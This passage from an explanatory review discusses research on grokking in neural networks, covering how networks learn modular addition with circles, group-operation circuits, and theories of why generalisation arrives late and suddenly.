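if *a* + *b* = *c* + *d*, then E(*a*) + E(*b*) = E(*c*) + E(*d*)

Four vectors that satisfy this condition are the corners of a parallelogram. If the numbers' vectors satisfy it for every such pair of sums, they lie evenly spaced along a straight line.

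The training sums can force this arrangement. In one example, the numbers run from 0 to 5. The sums 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 have the same answer, so E(0) + E(4) = E(1) + E(3). Likewise, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 give E(1) + E(5) = E(2) + E(4). Adding the two equations and cancelling the shared terms leaves E(0) + E(5) = E(2) + E(3). A model that has also trained on 0 + 5 can therefore answer 2 + 3 without having seen it. Eight well-chosen sums out of the 21 possible sums are enough to fix the arrangement of all six numbers.

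This reasoning assumes that the decoder never gives two different inputs the same answer. A flexible decoder can break that assumption by learning separately that two unrelated vectors both mean 4. It then fits the training data without any parallelogram, which is memorisation in this model.

Liu and colleagues measure the arrangement with a representation quality index, the share of all possible parallelograms that the trained vectors actually form. Random vectors score about 0 and a perfect line scores 1. For the numbers 0 to 9, their theory predicts a critical training-set size of about 40% of the sums, or 22 of the 55. Below that, the training sums usually allow several arrangements. In experiments, the number of steps needed to reach an index of 0.95 changed sharply at about the same point, and above it more data meant fewer steps. This helps Jen D.'s account by giving a needed reason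 why more data shortens the delay. More sums constrain the vectors more, so the right arrangement forms faster.

Liu and colleagues also predicted each model's accuracy from its parallelograms alone, and the predictions agreed well with the measured accuracy. But that agreement is partly due to the experiment's design. The step that adds the vectors was fixed, and each vector in that test was a single number, so the model had few other ways to generalise. The researchers point out that with longer vectors, the index can be near 0 in a model that generalises well, because the decoder can ignore every dimension except the one that contains the line.

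The condition can't hold exactly for modular addition, because it would require every step from one number to the next to be the same vector *v*. On a 97-hour clock, 97 of these steps lead back to the start, so 97*v* = 0. Then *v* must be zero, and all the numbers would share one vector. A circle is the natural alternative, and Liu and colleagues found one in a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. A plot of the two main directions of its embeddings showed no visible structure when the network had fitted only its training set, but the numbers formed a circle by the time test accuracy was perfect.

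### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues used the weights of their transformer for addition modulo 113 to work out how it calculates an answer. This goes further than finding a circle in a plot, which doesn't show that the network uses the circle.

First, the embedding places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* is at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. At *k* = 1, the numbers go round the circle in their usual order. At *k* = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before, so the nearest neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105.

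The middle of the network then adds the two angles, using the trigonometric identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A full turn changes nothing, so 113 counts as 0 without any extra step.

Finally, the output weights score every candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

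This score is 1 when *c* is the right answer and lower for every other candidate. The network adds up the scores across its frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

For example, on a clock with seven hours, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5 add up to 8, which is 1 modulo 7. At frequency 1, their angles are 154.3° and 257.1°, which add up to 411.4°. That is a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle of the number 1. The table gives the score of each candidate.

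| Candidate *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency places those neighbours further from the right answer and increases the lead to 1.60.

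Larger clocks need the extra frequencies much more than smaller ones do. With 113 numbers, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of just 0.0015, so a little noise could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the lead would be about 2.4.

There is strong evidence that the network works this way. Its output weights consist almost entirely of a cosine and a sine for each of the 113 answers at those five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole matrix. The weights therefore represent the relations between categories quite literally, by assigning each category a place on the circles.

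Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation with ablations, which means deleting part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. In the last hidden layer, ten directions carry the five cosines and five sines. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability.

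So the structure exists, and damaging it ruins performance, as the relation claim predicts. But the description is incomplete. The formula leaves 5% of the variation in the network's scores unexplained, and 79 of the 512 hidden-layer neurons didn't fit a single frequency well. Nanda and colleagues also followed the structure through training, which is relevant to the cause claim.

### The clock and the pizza

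Another network can have the same circles and use them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. They call the method of adding angles the clock algorithm. It requires the network to multiply the two inputs' cosines and sines, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input position contributes. When they fixed the attention in some networks so that every position contributed equally, those networks learned another method, the pizza algorithm.

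The pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' vectors, which gives the point halfway between them, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to identify the line nearest the point, which is like cutting the circle into pizza slices and assigning two opposite slices to each answer. It can do this with absolute values, without multiplying its inputs.

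In this method, however, a candidate's score depends on more than the sum:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

On the seven-hour clock, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At frequency 1, the clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three sums, but the pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. The score for 2 + 6 is low because 2 and 6 lie almost opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Combining circles helps here too, because the pizza score for 2 + 6 is 0.90 at frequency 2. In one of the pizza networks, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles together gave 91.4%.

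The extra factor makes the two methods easy to tell apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles in that network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. They then gradually varied the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock, which came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Some networks seem to mix the two methods.

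Many networks had no clear circles. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect test accuracy, 34.31% counted as circular, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these to future work.

That is the largest gap in the evidence for the relation claim. The claim could still be true, because a line or a looping curve is also a structure and may well reflect how the numbers combine. The test for circularity is also strict. It requires each of the four main directions of the embeddings to follow a single wave almost exactly, so a network that has circles can still fail if its main directions mix two frequencies. But we can't assume that every network with perfect test accuracy works like the few that researchers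 have decoded.

### Rearrangements of five objects

Numbers on a clock are an unusually simple case, since the order of addition doesn't matter. Rearrangements are more complicated, because swapping the first two of five objects and then moving the last one to the front gives a different result from doing the same steps in the opposite order. Power and colleagues first observed grokking on tables that included the one for combining the 120 rearrangements of five objects.

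Clock addition and combining rearrangements are both examples of a group, which in mathematics is a set with a rule for combining any two members, in which every combination can be undone. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks use one general method for all groups. The method relies on matrix representations, where "representation" has a narrower, mathematical meaning than a network's internal patterns. A matrix representation assigns each member *g* a matrix ρ(*g*) so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their combination, or ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*).

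On this account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*. If *c* is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For numbers on a clock, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is twice the score Nanda and colleagues found, so their algorithm is a special case of this one.

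Chughtai and colleagues found two matrix representations in a network trained on the 120 rearrangements. One uses 4-by-4 matrices. The other is the sign, which is +1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for each of the 16 entries in a 4-by-4 matrix and one for the sign. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that matched the 4-by-4 product raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Networks trained on six other groups fitted the same description, but which representations they learned varied with the random seed.

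Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and disagreed. They found no evidence that the network stores or multiplies matrices, apart from the sign. They think its neurons track cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that share a certain property, such as moving object 1 to position 5.

One such neuron helps detect whether object 1 ends up in position 5. This happens only if the first rearrangement moves object 1 to the position that the second rearrangement sends to position 5. The neuron gets one number from each rearrangement. The first number might be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where object 1 goes. The second is the negative of the value for the position that gets sent to 5. The numbers cancel if the positions match; otherwise, their total is positive or negative. A neuron passes on only positive totals, so the network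 needs other neurons with the signs reversed to catch the negative ones. These neurons signal that object 1 is *not* in position 5. There are 25 combinations of object and position, which together identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on this task and tested specific predictions. If the method depends on cancellation, reversing the sign of both inputs to every neuron should not reduce accuracy, and it stayed at 100%. Accuracy should collapse when only one input is reversed, and it fell to 0%. They also replaced the rule that discards negative totals with an absolute value, so that a single neuron could detect any mismatch. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Networks rarely improve this much when someone changes their basic operation after training, and the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

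This shows how hard it is to tell what a network represents, even a tiny one for which researchers can check every input. Each team's ablations seemed to confirm its explanation. An ablation shows that part of the network matters, but two different accounts of what that part does can fit the same result.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that each team had seen part of the answer. They found that the network learns a small set of vectors, which the matrices only shuffle. For rearrangements of five objects, one such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement shuffles them just as it shuffles the objects. This makes it fairly clear why both accounts seemed to work. Each shuffling of the vectors can be written as a 4-by-4 matrix, and the rearrangements that send one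 given vector to another form a coset.

They also used a stricter test than ablation. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and calculates an accuracy the network is certain to reach. If the explanation is good, the program can take shortcuts and still guarantee a high accuracy. With their own explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. But the new explanation may still be incomplete, because the guaranteed accuracy was below 95% for more than half of the networks.

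### Newer work

Later research has found similar structure in other networks and tasks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which take in their inputs one at a time, also learn modular addition using a few frequencies. *Learning words in groups* (2025) extends the analysis from combining two members of a group to longer formulas built from them, and again uses matrix representations to explain why networks can find simple solutions that generalise. According to *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the end point of training on a group task can be computed before training begins. If that holds up, the structure of the task largely determines what the network comes to represent.

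Researchers are still working out the details of the algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote, in which many neurons contribute waves that line up at the right answer.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) is more troublesome for the relation claim. It found that in MLPs trained on modular addition, the input weights follow something close to a square wave, which jumps between two values. Each neuron's wave has a phase (how far it is shifted), and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, which is angle addition again. But the pattern largely survived when many of the training answers were wrong and the networks never generalised. The researchers extracted the phases from networks with 0.40% accuracy and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8%. They also recovered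 substantial accuracy from networks that had fitted their training data but not yet grokked.

If the relation claim is right, grokked networks should represent relations much more strongly than networks that have only memorised. On this evidence, the memorising networks may already represent the relations, but only roughly. Liu and colleagues saw a hint of this in their transformer, whose random starting weights already contained some of the structure needed for generalisation. But the 95.8% probably overstates how much the failed networks had learned, because the researchers themselves supplied the clean form of the idealised networks, and someone who didn't already know what to look for might have found very little.

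### What the network represents

The only thing the circles have in common is that combining two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. They don't show that a network represents 5 as less than 6, or even that it represents 5 and 6 as neighbours, since at frequency 14 the two numbers are 14 places apart.

The arrangement is also specific to the task. To multiply modulo 7, leaving out 0, by adding angles, a network would have to place the numbers around the circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, in which each number is three times the one before, modulo 7. The neighbours of 1 would then be 3 and 5, whereas for addition at frequency 1 they are 0 and 2. A network trained on one operation would therefore have the wrong circle for the other, even though the symbols are the same.

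In the networks researchers have decoded, "representing relations" means having a geometry that fits one operation and using it to compute the answer. This supports the relation claim for arithmetic, though the claim may not hold for networks nobody has decoded. It differs greatly from Jen D.'s picture of a network that compares a likely answer with its abstraction of similar ones. Nanda and colleagues' network has no likely answer to compare until it has used the circles to compute the scores.

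## Does the new structure cause the late jump?

Nanda and colleagues' transformer adds numbers by rotating them around circles, and it fails without the circles. The cause claim is that the growth of such a structure also produces the delay and the jump. Researchers have tested this by tracking the structure during training and by interfering with it.

### Following the circles through training

Nanda and colleagues knew from the finished network which five frequencies mattered, so they could measure how much the network relied on them at earlier points in training. They wrote the network's scores for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves, much as a sound can be split into tones, and then deleted some of the waves.

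The restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the waves for the sum *a* + *b* at the five frequencies. If it is low, the circles can produce the right answers by themselves.

The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the five frequencies. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread across all 56 frequencies, and deleting five should barely affect them. A low excluded loss therefore means that the network can still answer its training examples from memory, and a high one means that it needs the circles.

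| Phase | Passes through the training set | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 passes of the middle phase, the ordinary training and test curves barely change, but the network gradually stops answering its training examples from memory and starts computing the answers with the circles. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the circuit forms "well before" the jump. The jump comes during cleanup, when the total size of the weights falls sharply and weight decay removes the memorising solution.

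This is good evidence for half of the claim that the new structure causes the late jump. The structure grows during most of the delay, but the jump coincides with the removal of something else.

The division isn't exact. The restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, which is also when the weights concentrate most sharply on the five frequencies, so the network is still refining its circles when test accuracy rises. The measures can also be calculated only in hindsight, because they require knowing which frequencies the network ends up using.

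### How a gradual change produces a jump

It may seem odd that a half-built circuit does so little for test accuracy. A simulation by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, helps to explain why. It replaces the network with two fixed tables of answers, one general and one memorised, and training changes only how strongly each table counts:

score of an answer = *w*(gen) · general table + *w*(mem) · memorised table

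Both tables support the right answer on a training example. On a test example, the general table still does, but the memorised table supports a wrong one.

Suppose *w*(mem) falls smoothly from 10 to 2 while *w*(gen) rises smoothly from 1 to 10. The right answer always wins on the training examples. On the test examples, it loses 1 to 10 at first and still loses when *w*(gen) is 5 and *w*(mem) is 8. It wins as soon as *w*(gen) exceeds *w*(mem), so test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% even though neither table has changed suddenly. In a real network, some test examples would flip earlier than others, spreading the rise over many steps.

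On this picture, the growth of the general solution and the decline of the memorised one together determine when accuracy jumps, so a sudden jump is not evidence that the network has suddenly formed an abstraction.

### The memorised answers do not survive

The excluded loss also tests whether the memorised answers survive grokking, as the checking claim requires. At the end of the memorisation phase, deleting the circles still leaves the network doing fairly well on its training examples. After grokking, deleting them ruins its performance on those examples, so the network has replaced its memorised answers.

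Training accuracy stays near 100% throughout, as expected from Jen D.'s account. But that doesn't show that the memories are intact, because the circles produce correct answers for both the training and test examples.

This evidence comes from a task in which one rule covers every example. If the training data contained real exceptions, a network would have to store them, and might well keep both a rule and some memorised answers. Keeping both wouldn't show that the network used one to check the other.

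### Why the general solution wins

Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes its predictions more confident. That usually takes larger weights, but weight decay shrinks them. Varma and colleagues argue that training therefore strengthens the more efficient solution, meaning the one that gets higher scores from weights of a given total size.

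Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store each new example. A rule that already gives the right answer for a new example doesn't need to change. There should therefore be a critical training-set size above which the rule becomes more efficient than memorising.

To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough real data that the circles accounted for over 95% of the size of their scores. With more data, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but the generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot with the random seed, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

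In "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency", Varma and colleagues used their theory to predict an effect that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. If a network that has already grokked continues training on only a small part of its data, memorising that part takes smaller weights than generalising, so the network should lose its ability to generalise. They trained networks on the full table for addition modulo 113 until the networks reached 100% accuracy, then continued on smaller subsets. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining cells fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. As they had also predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

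Jen D.'s account does not easily explain ungrokking. The smaller training set contained nothing new and nothing that contradicted the rule, and the network already answered all of it correctly. If grokked networks kept an abstraction because it was a truth to test other answers against, there would be no obvious reason to lose it here. The efficiency theory explains the loss by saying that the rule had become the less efficient way to fit the data.

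Near the critical size, the two solutions should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues looked for this semi-grokking in 200 runs, with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples (12% to 16% of the table). At least six runs clearly showed it, including one that rose late to 83% test accuracy and stayed there. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before they generalised fully. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows it but doesn't require it. It suggests that when memorised answers and a rule coexist in one network, they can compete, with the memorised answers lowering test accuracy.

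The theory also gives a reason why more data shortens the delay, which was hard to explain on Jen D.'s account. But Varma and colleagues don't explain why the delay grows so fast as the data shrinks, or why the general solution is slower to learn. When they made both solutions equally fast to learn in their simulation, the delay disappeared. So efficiency explains which solution the network ends up with, but the delay needs another explanation. They call the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since some networks grok without weight decay.

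### Why the general solution comes late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first fits its training data with the features it happens to start with and learns better ones only later. If its weights *w* stay close to their starting values *w*₀, its output for an input *x* is approximately

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀)

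Here ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) lists how much the output would change with each weight at the start of training. These numbers are fixed, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which is called lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

Multiplying the network's output by a large factor α makes training lazier. If α is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by the same amount, so the features hardly change. Enlarging the starting weights has a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues think this is why larger starting weights made networks grok in the *Omnigrok* experiments.

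Their main test task has no categories. Each input is a list of *D* numbers, and the target is ½(*β* · *x*)², where *β* is one hidden direction among the inputs. A network with fixed features needs roughly *D*² examples to learn this (about 10,000 when *D* = 100), while a network that can learn features needs roughly *D* (about 100). With a training set between those sizes, the second network can fit the training examples first and generalise later, once its weights line up with *β*. In the experiments, test loss first rose, because the network was fitting linear terms that the target doesn't contain, and fell later as the weights lined up.

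Increasing α lengthened the delay, and decreasing α eliminated it. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the learning rate so that the outputs initially changed at the same speed for every α, so this is a fairly good test of feature learning and not just of faster training. Changing α also eliminated the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues decoded, and in a network trained on MNIST whose starting weights remained as large as before.

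They also found a network that grokked on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, while the total size of its weights increased, so shrinking weights can't be the whole explanation of grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between weight size and delayed generalisation as still unclear.

The α experiments are some of the best evidence for a broad version of the cause claim, in which the delay is the time the network takes to learn useful features. They support Jen D.'s version much less strongly, because a direction such as *β* is a feature but not a relation between categories, and is hard to describe as a higher-order truth.

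### Where the sharpness comes from

Lyu and colleagues derived that the change happens at about *t* = (1/λ) · log α, where α is the scale of the starting weights, not of the output. During the lazy phase, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to αe^(−λ*t*), while their direction barely changes. The phase ends when this factor falls to about 1, and solving αe^(−λ*t*) = 1 for *t* gives the formula.

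The proof also explains the jump. When α is very large, the network is still lazy at 90% of that time and has left the lazy phase by 110%. The same holds for 99% and 101% if α is large enough, so the change takes up a smaller share of the wait as α grows. When Lyu and colleagues trained a network on modular addition without weight decay, it still generalised in the end, but test accuracy no longer rose sharply. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise describes a fast approach to the lazy solution and a slow drift to the rich one, with a later, less sharp transition without weight decay.

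The formula matches experiments better for weight decay than for starting weights. It implies that cutting λ to a tenth makes the wait ten times as long, close to the nearly ninefold increase in Manir and Rupa's MLP. It also implies that raising α from 10 to 100 only doubles the wait, but Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, found that the delay grew almost linearly with the scale of the starting weights. Their result doesn't clearly contradict the formula, because the proof covers weak weight decay and very large starting weights, while they used strong decay and more moderate scales.

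This mechanism can also produce a later solution that is worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the early solution generalises and the late one overfits. The network reached perfect training and test accuracy, but after much longer training its test accuracy suddenly dropped, which they call misgrokking. The transition can therefore improve or damage generalisation, depending on whether the solution that weight decay favours suits the data.

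The proof also has a gap. Xu, Vardi and Safran point out that the general theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best late solution, so it doesn't by itself prove that a network will grok.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the delay comes from lazy training. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of what happens when a network is badly initialised in the lazy regime. But in *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) still saw grokking after carefully tuning the scale of the starting weights. They conclude that lazy training may not be the only cause.

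### Amplifying the slow gradients

Jen D.'s evidence about fast and slow learning comes from Grokfast, the method of Lee and colleagues. At each training step, the gradient gives the slope of the loss for every weight. Some of these slopes keep pointing the same way for a long time, while others change direction from step to step. Grokfast amplifies the persistent part with a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and suppresses fast ones. In its simplest form, the filter averages the last 100 gradients, multiplies the average by 5 and adds it to the current gradient *g*:

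new gradient = *g* + 5 × (average of the last 100 gradients)

If a weight's slope is 1 at every step, the average is 1 and the new slope is 6. If the slope alternates between 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the new slope equals the original at each step.

On multiplication modulo 97, Grokfast cut the number of steps needed to reach 95% test accuracy from 39,890 to 2,940. Switching it on only after the network had fitted its training data reduced this to 1,920. Combining Grokfast with a suitable amount of weight decay made grokking about 50 times as fast as in the original run.

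This is a large effect, but it doesn't show what the slow gradients encode. The filter works on each weight separately and uses no information about categories or how they are related. It would amplify any steady push on the weights, whether it built a circle, removed memorised answers or made the network more confident in them. To find out which, researchers would need to measure how the slow gradients change an already decoded structure, such as the five frequencies.

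Two of Lee and colleagues' results also count against the simple view that fast gradients memorise and slow ones generalise. Training with only the slow part was unstable and did not converge, so the network needed both parts. And a network trained with Grokfast ended up about 16 times closer to its starting weights than an ordinary one. The filter does more than speed up ordinary training, so we may not learn much about an ordinary run from its effects.

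*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) speeds up grokking by making a network learn at the same speed along all the main directions of its gradient, so the slowest no longer delay the rest. Unlike the previous method, it doesn't separate slow changes from fast ones over time. Its success suggests that part of the delay is an ordinary problem of uneven learning speeds. The useful structure may still lie in the slow directions, but neither method shows that it does.

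### Changing the embeddings directly

Researchers have tried both preventing the structure and supplying it in advance. The second kind of experiment gives much better evidence.

Salah and Yevick trained an MLP on addition modulo 53. By pass 300, it had fitted its training data and faint regular patterns were beginning to appear in the similarities between its embeddings. The patterns were clearer by pass 450, as test accuracy started to rise. When Salah and Yevick froze the embeddings at their random starting values, no pattern appeared and grokking was "suppressed".

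They describe the frozen run in a single sentence, so it's hard to know how far the result extends. Freezing the embeddings also stops weight decay from shrinking them and leaves the network with fewer weights to adjust. In principle, a later layer could still learn the structure if the frozen vectors are long enough to keep the 53 numbers independent. Lyu and colleagues' network grokked on modular addition even though it had no trainable embeddings as such, only a fixed code for each number. So training must be able to form the structure somewhere, but not necessarily in the embeddings.

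Xu, Ni and colleagues tried the opposite intervention. They trained a network on a quarter of the table for addition modulo 113 and gave it the numbers in one of four forms:

| How the network received each number | What the form contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A separate symbol for each number | nothing about the numbers | clear delay and jump |
| An embedding from an OpenAI text model | general information about numbers | clear delay and jump |
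| Binary digits | the order of the numbers | steady improvement |
| Cosines and sines at chosen frequencies | the circles | training and test accuracy rose together |

The network that started with the right circles had no delay, as expected if forming the circles causes the late jump. The text model's embeddings contained general information about numbers, but this was not enough to remove the delay, presumably because they didn't arrange the numbers in a way that suited modular addition. Binary digits helped with addition but did not remove the jump for modular multiplication, which fits the earlier finding that a useful arrangement is specific to one operation.

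The four networks also provide evidence in the dispute about lazy training. Xu, Ni and colleagues measured how far the features ∇*f* had moved from their starting values and found similar changes in all four. If lazy training alone determined the delay, we would expect the networks that grokked to have changed their features later than the others.

In most tasks, nobody knows the right embeddings in advance. Xu, Ni and colleagues therefore trained a small network first and used its learned embeddings as the starting point for a larger one. This nearly removed the delay, even when the small network was an MLP and the large one a transformer. In one comparison, the gap between reaching 95% training accuracy and reaching 95% test accuracy was 46 passes with transferred embeddings and 1,119 with Grokfast. For an eight-layer transformer, training both networks took about a fifth as long as training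 the large one from scratch.

They also transferred embeddings from eight different points in the small network's training. The better the small network generalised at that point, the better the large one did, and only embeddings from a small network that had grokked gave near-perfect accuracy with little delay. The large network's design can't explain the improvement because it was the same each time. The later embeddings may also have differed in size, which could explain some of the improvement, but the results with ready-made circles suggest that the embeddings' arrangement is the more likely reason.

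These experiments make a good case that lacking a suitable structure causes much of the delay on arithmetic tasks. They don't explain why ordinary training takes so long to build that structure, since the small network has to build it first. They also don't show that the structure must describe relations between categories. In another task, each example has 80,000 numbers, and only the first two determine which of two categories it belongs to. A network with three hidden neurons can classify at most 75% of these examples correctly. Yet its first layer picks out the two numbers that matter, and the researchers prove that a larger network using that layer can, under certain assumptions, generalise almost perfectly after one training step. The layer mostly gives the larger network information about which inputs to ignore.

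In a 2026 study, Xu, Vardi and Safran vary the training settings and keep the inputs the same. They prove that a small enough weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long, and show that other settings remove it. In their experiments, the delay in non-linear neural networks depended on the settings in much the same way. But the model in their proof is linear, with fixed features, so its delay can't be the time it takes to learn a new representation.

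## Can a model grok when there is nothing to abstract?

Giving a network the right features removes the delay on modular addition, so forming those features probably accounts for much of the delay. But Jen D. uses the abstraction layer to explain grokking in general. If a model shows the delay and the jump without forming any new features, the cause claim is false as a general account. Researchers have found several such models, and some are simple enough to work out by hand.

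### A student that copies a teacher

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear "student" to copy a linear "teacher". Each input is a list of random numbers, and the teacher's output is a weighted sum of them. The teacher's weights are also random, so the student has no categories or pattern to discover and only has to find the weights.

Let *D* be the student's weights minus the teacher's, so the student's error on an input *x* is *D* · *x*. The test loss is the average squared error over all possible inputs. The inputs vary equally in every direction, so the test loss counts every part of *D* equally.

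The training loss doesn't, because a finite sample varies more in some directions than in others by chance. Let ν be the variance of the training inputs along one direction. Gradient descent shrinks the part of *D* in that direction in proportion to e^(−2ην*t*), where η is the learning rate and *t* the number of steps. Apart from a shared constant, the direction then contributes

to the test loss: e^(−4ην*t*)

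to the training loss: ν · e^(−4ην*t*)

If ν is 0.01 for a direction, the student learns it a hundred times more slowly than a direction where ν is 1, and the same error there adds only a hundredth as much to the training loss. The student can therefore fit the training examples well while it is still badly wrong in that direction, and the error counts in full on new inputs.

How small ν gets depends on *r*, the number of input dimensions per training example. For large samples with *r* below 1, the smallest ν is about (1 − √*r*)², which is 0.47 at *r* = 0.1 and 0.0026 at *r* = 0.9. Late in training, the slowest directions dominate both losses. The losses then fall at the same rate, but the test loss is 1/(1 − √*r*)² times as large, or 380 times at *r* = 0.9. The delay is the time the test loss needs to make up that factor:

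delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √*r*)) / (2η(1 − √*r*)²)

With η = 0.01, this gives about 41 steps at *r* = 0.1 and about 56,000 at *r* = 0.9. So more training data shortens the delay, as it does in modular arithmetic, though here the extra data has no structure to reveal. If *r* is above 1, the training inputs don't vary in some directions. Without weight decay, training never corrects the student's errors in those directions, so the student never generalises fully.

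### How a steady fall becomes a jump

The teacher's answers are numbers, so Levi and colleagues count an answer as accurate if its squared error is below a fixed tolerance. The table shows a run calculated from their equations, with *r* = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.001, as in one of their experiments.

| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
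|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.051 | 66% | 11% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 0.022 | 95% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.00006 | 0.0086 | 100% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 23,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 100% | 96% |

The delay here is about 20,000 steps rather than the 56,000 given by the short formula, which assumes a far smaller tolerance. The student still takes nearly ten times as long to reach 95% on new inputs as on its training examples.

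The test loss falls throughout the run. Test accuracy stays low while most errors are well above the tolerance, and rises once errors begin to drop below it. Levi and colleagues write that "nothing particularly interesting is happening at this threshold", and they call grokking in this model an artefact of how accuracy is defined.

In this example the rise isn't very sudden, though it looks steeper on a logarithmic axis. But the same rule can produce a sudden jump when each answer is a list of numbers and the tolerance applies to their average squared error. That average varies less from one example to the next, so most examples come within the tolerance at about the same time. With 50 numbers per answer, accuracy rises from about 0.1% when the test loss is twice the tolerance to nearly 100% when it is half the tolerance.

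Classifiers have no tolerance, but the simulation by Varma and colleagues shows that their accuracy can jump in a similar way.

This explanation accounts for how a smooth fall in test loss can produce a late rise in accuracy, so it applies only where test loss is already falling. In the famous division run, test loss rose for most of the period before test accuracy improved. Something else must have kept that network from generalising, whatever made the final rise in accuracy look steep.

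### A teacher whose answer is always zero

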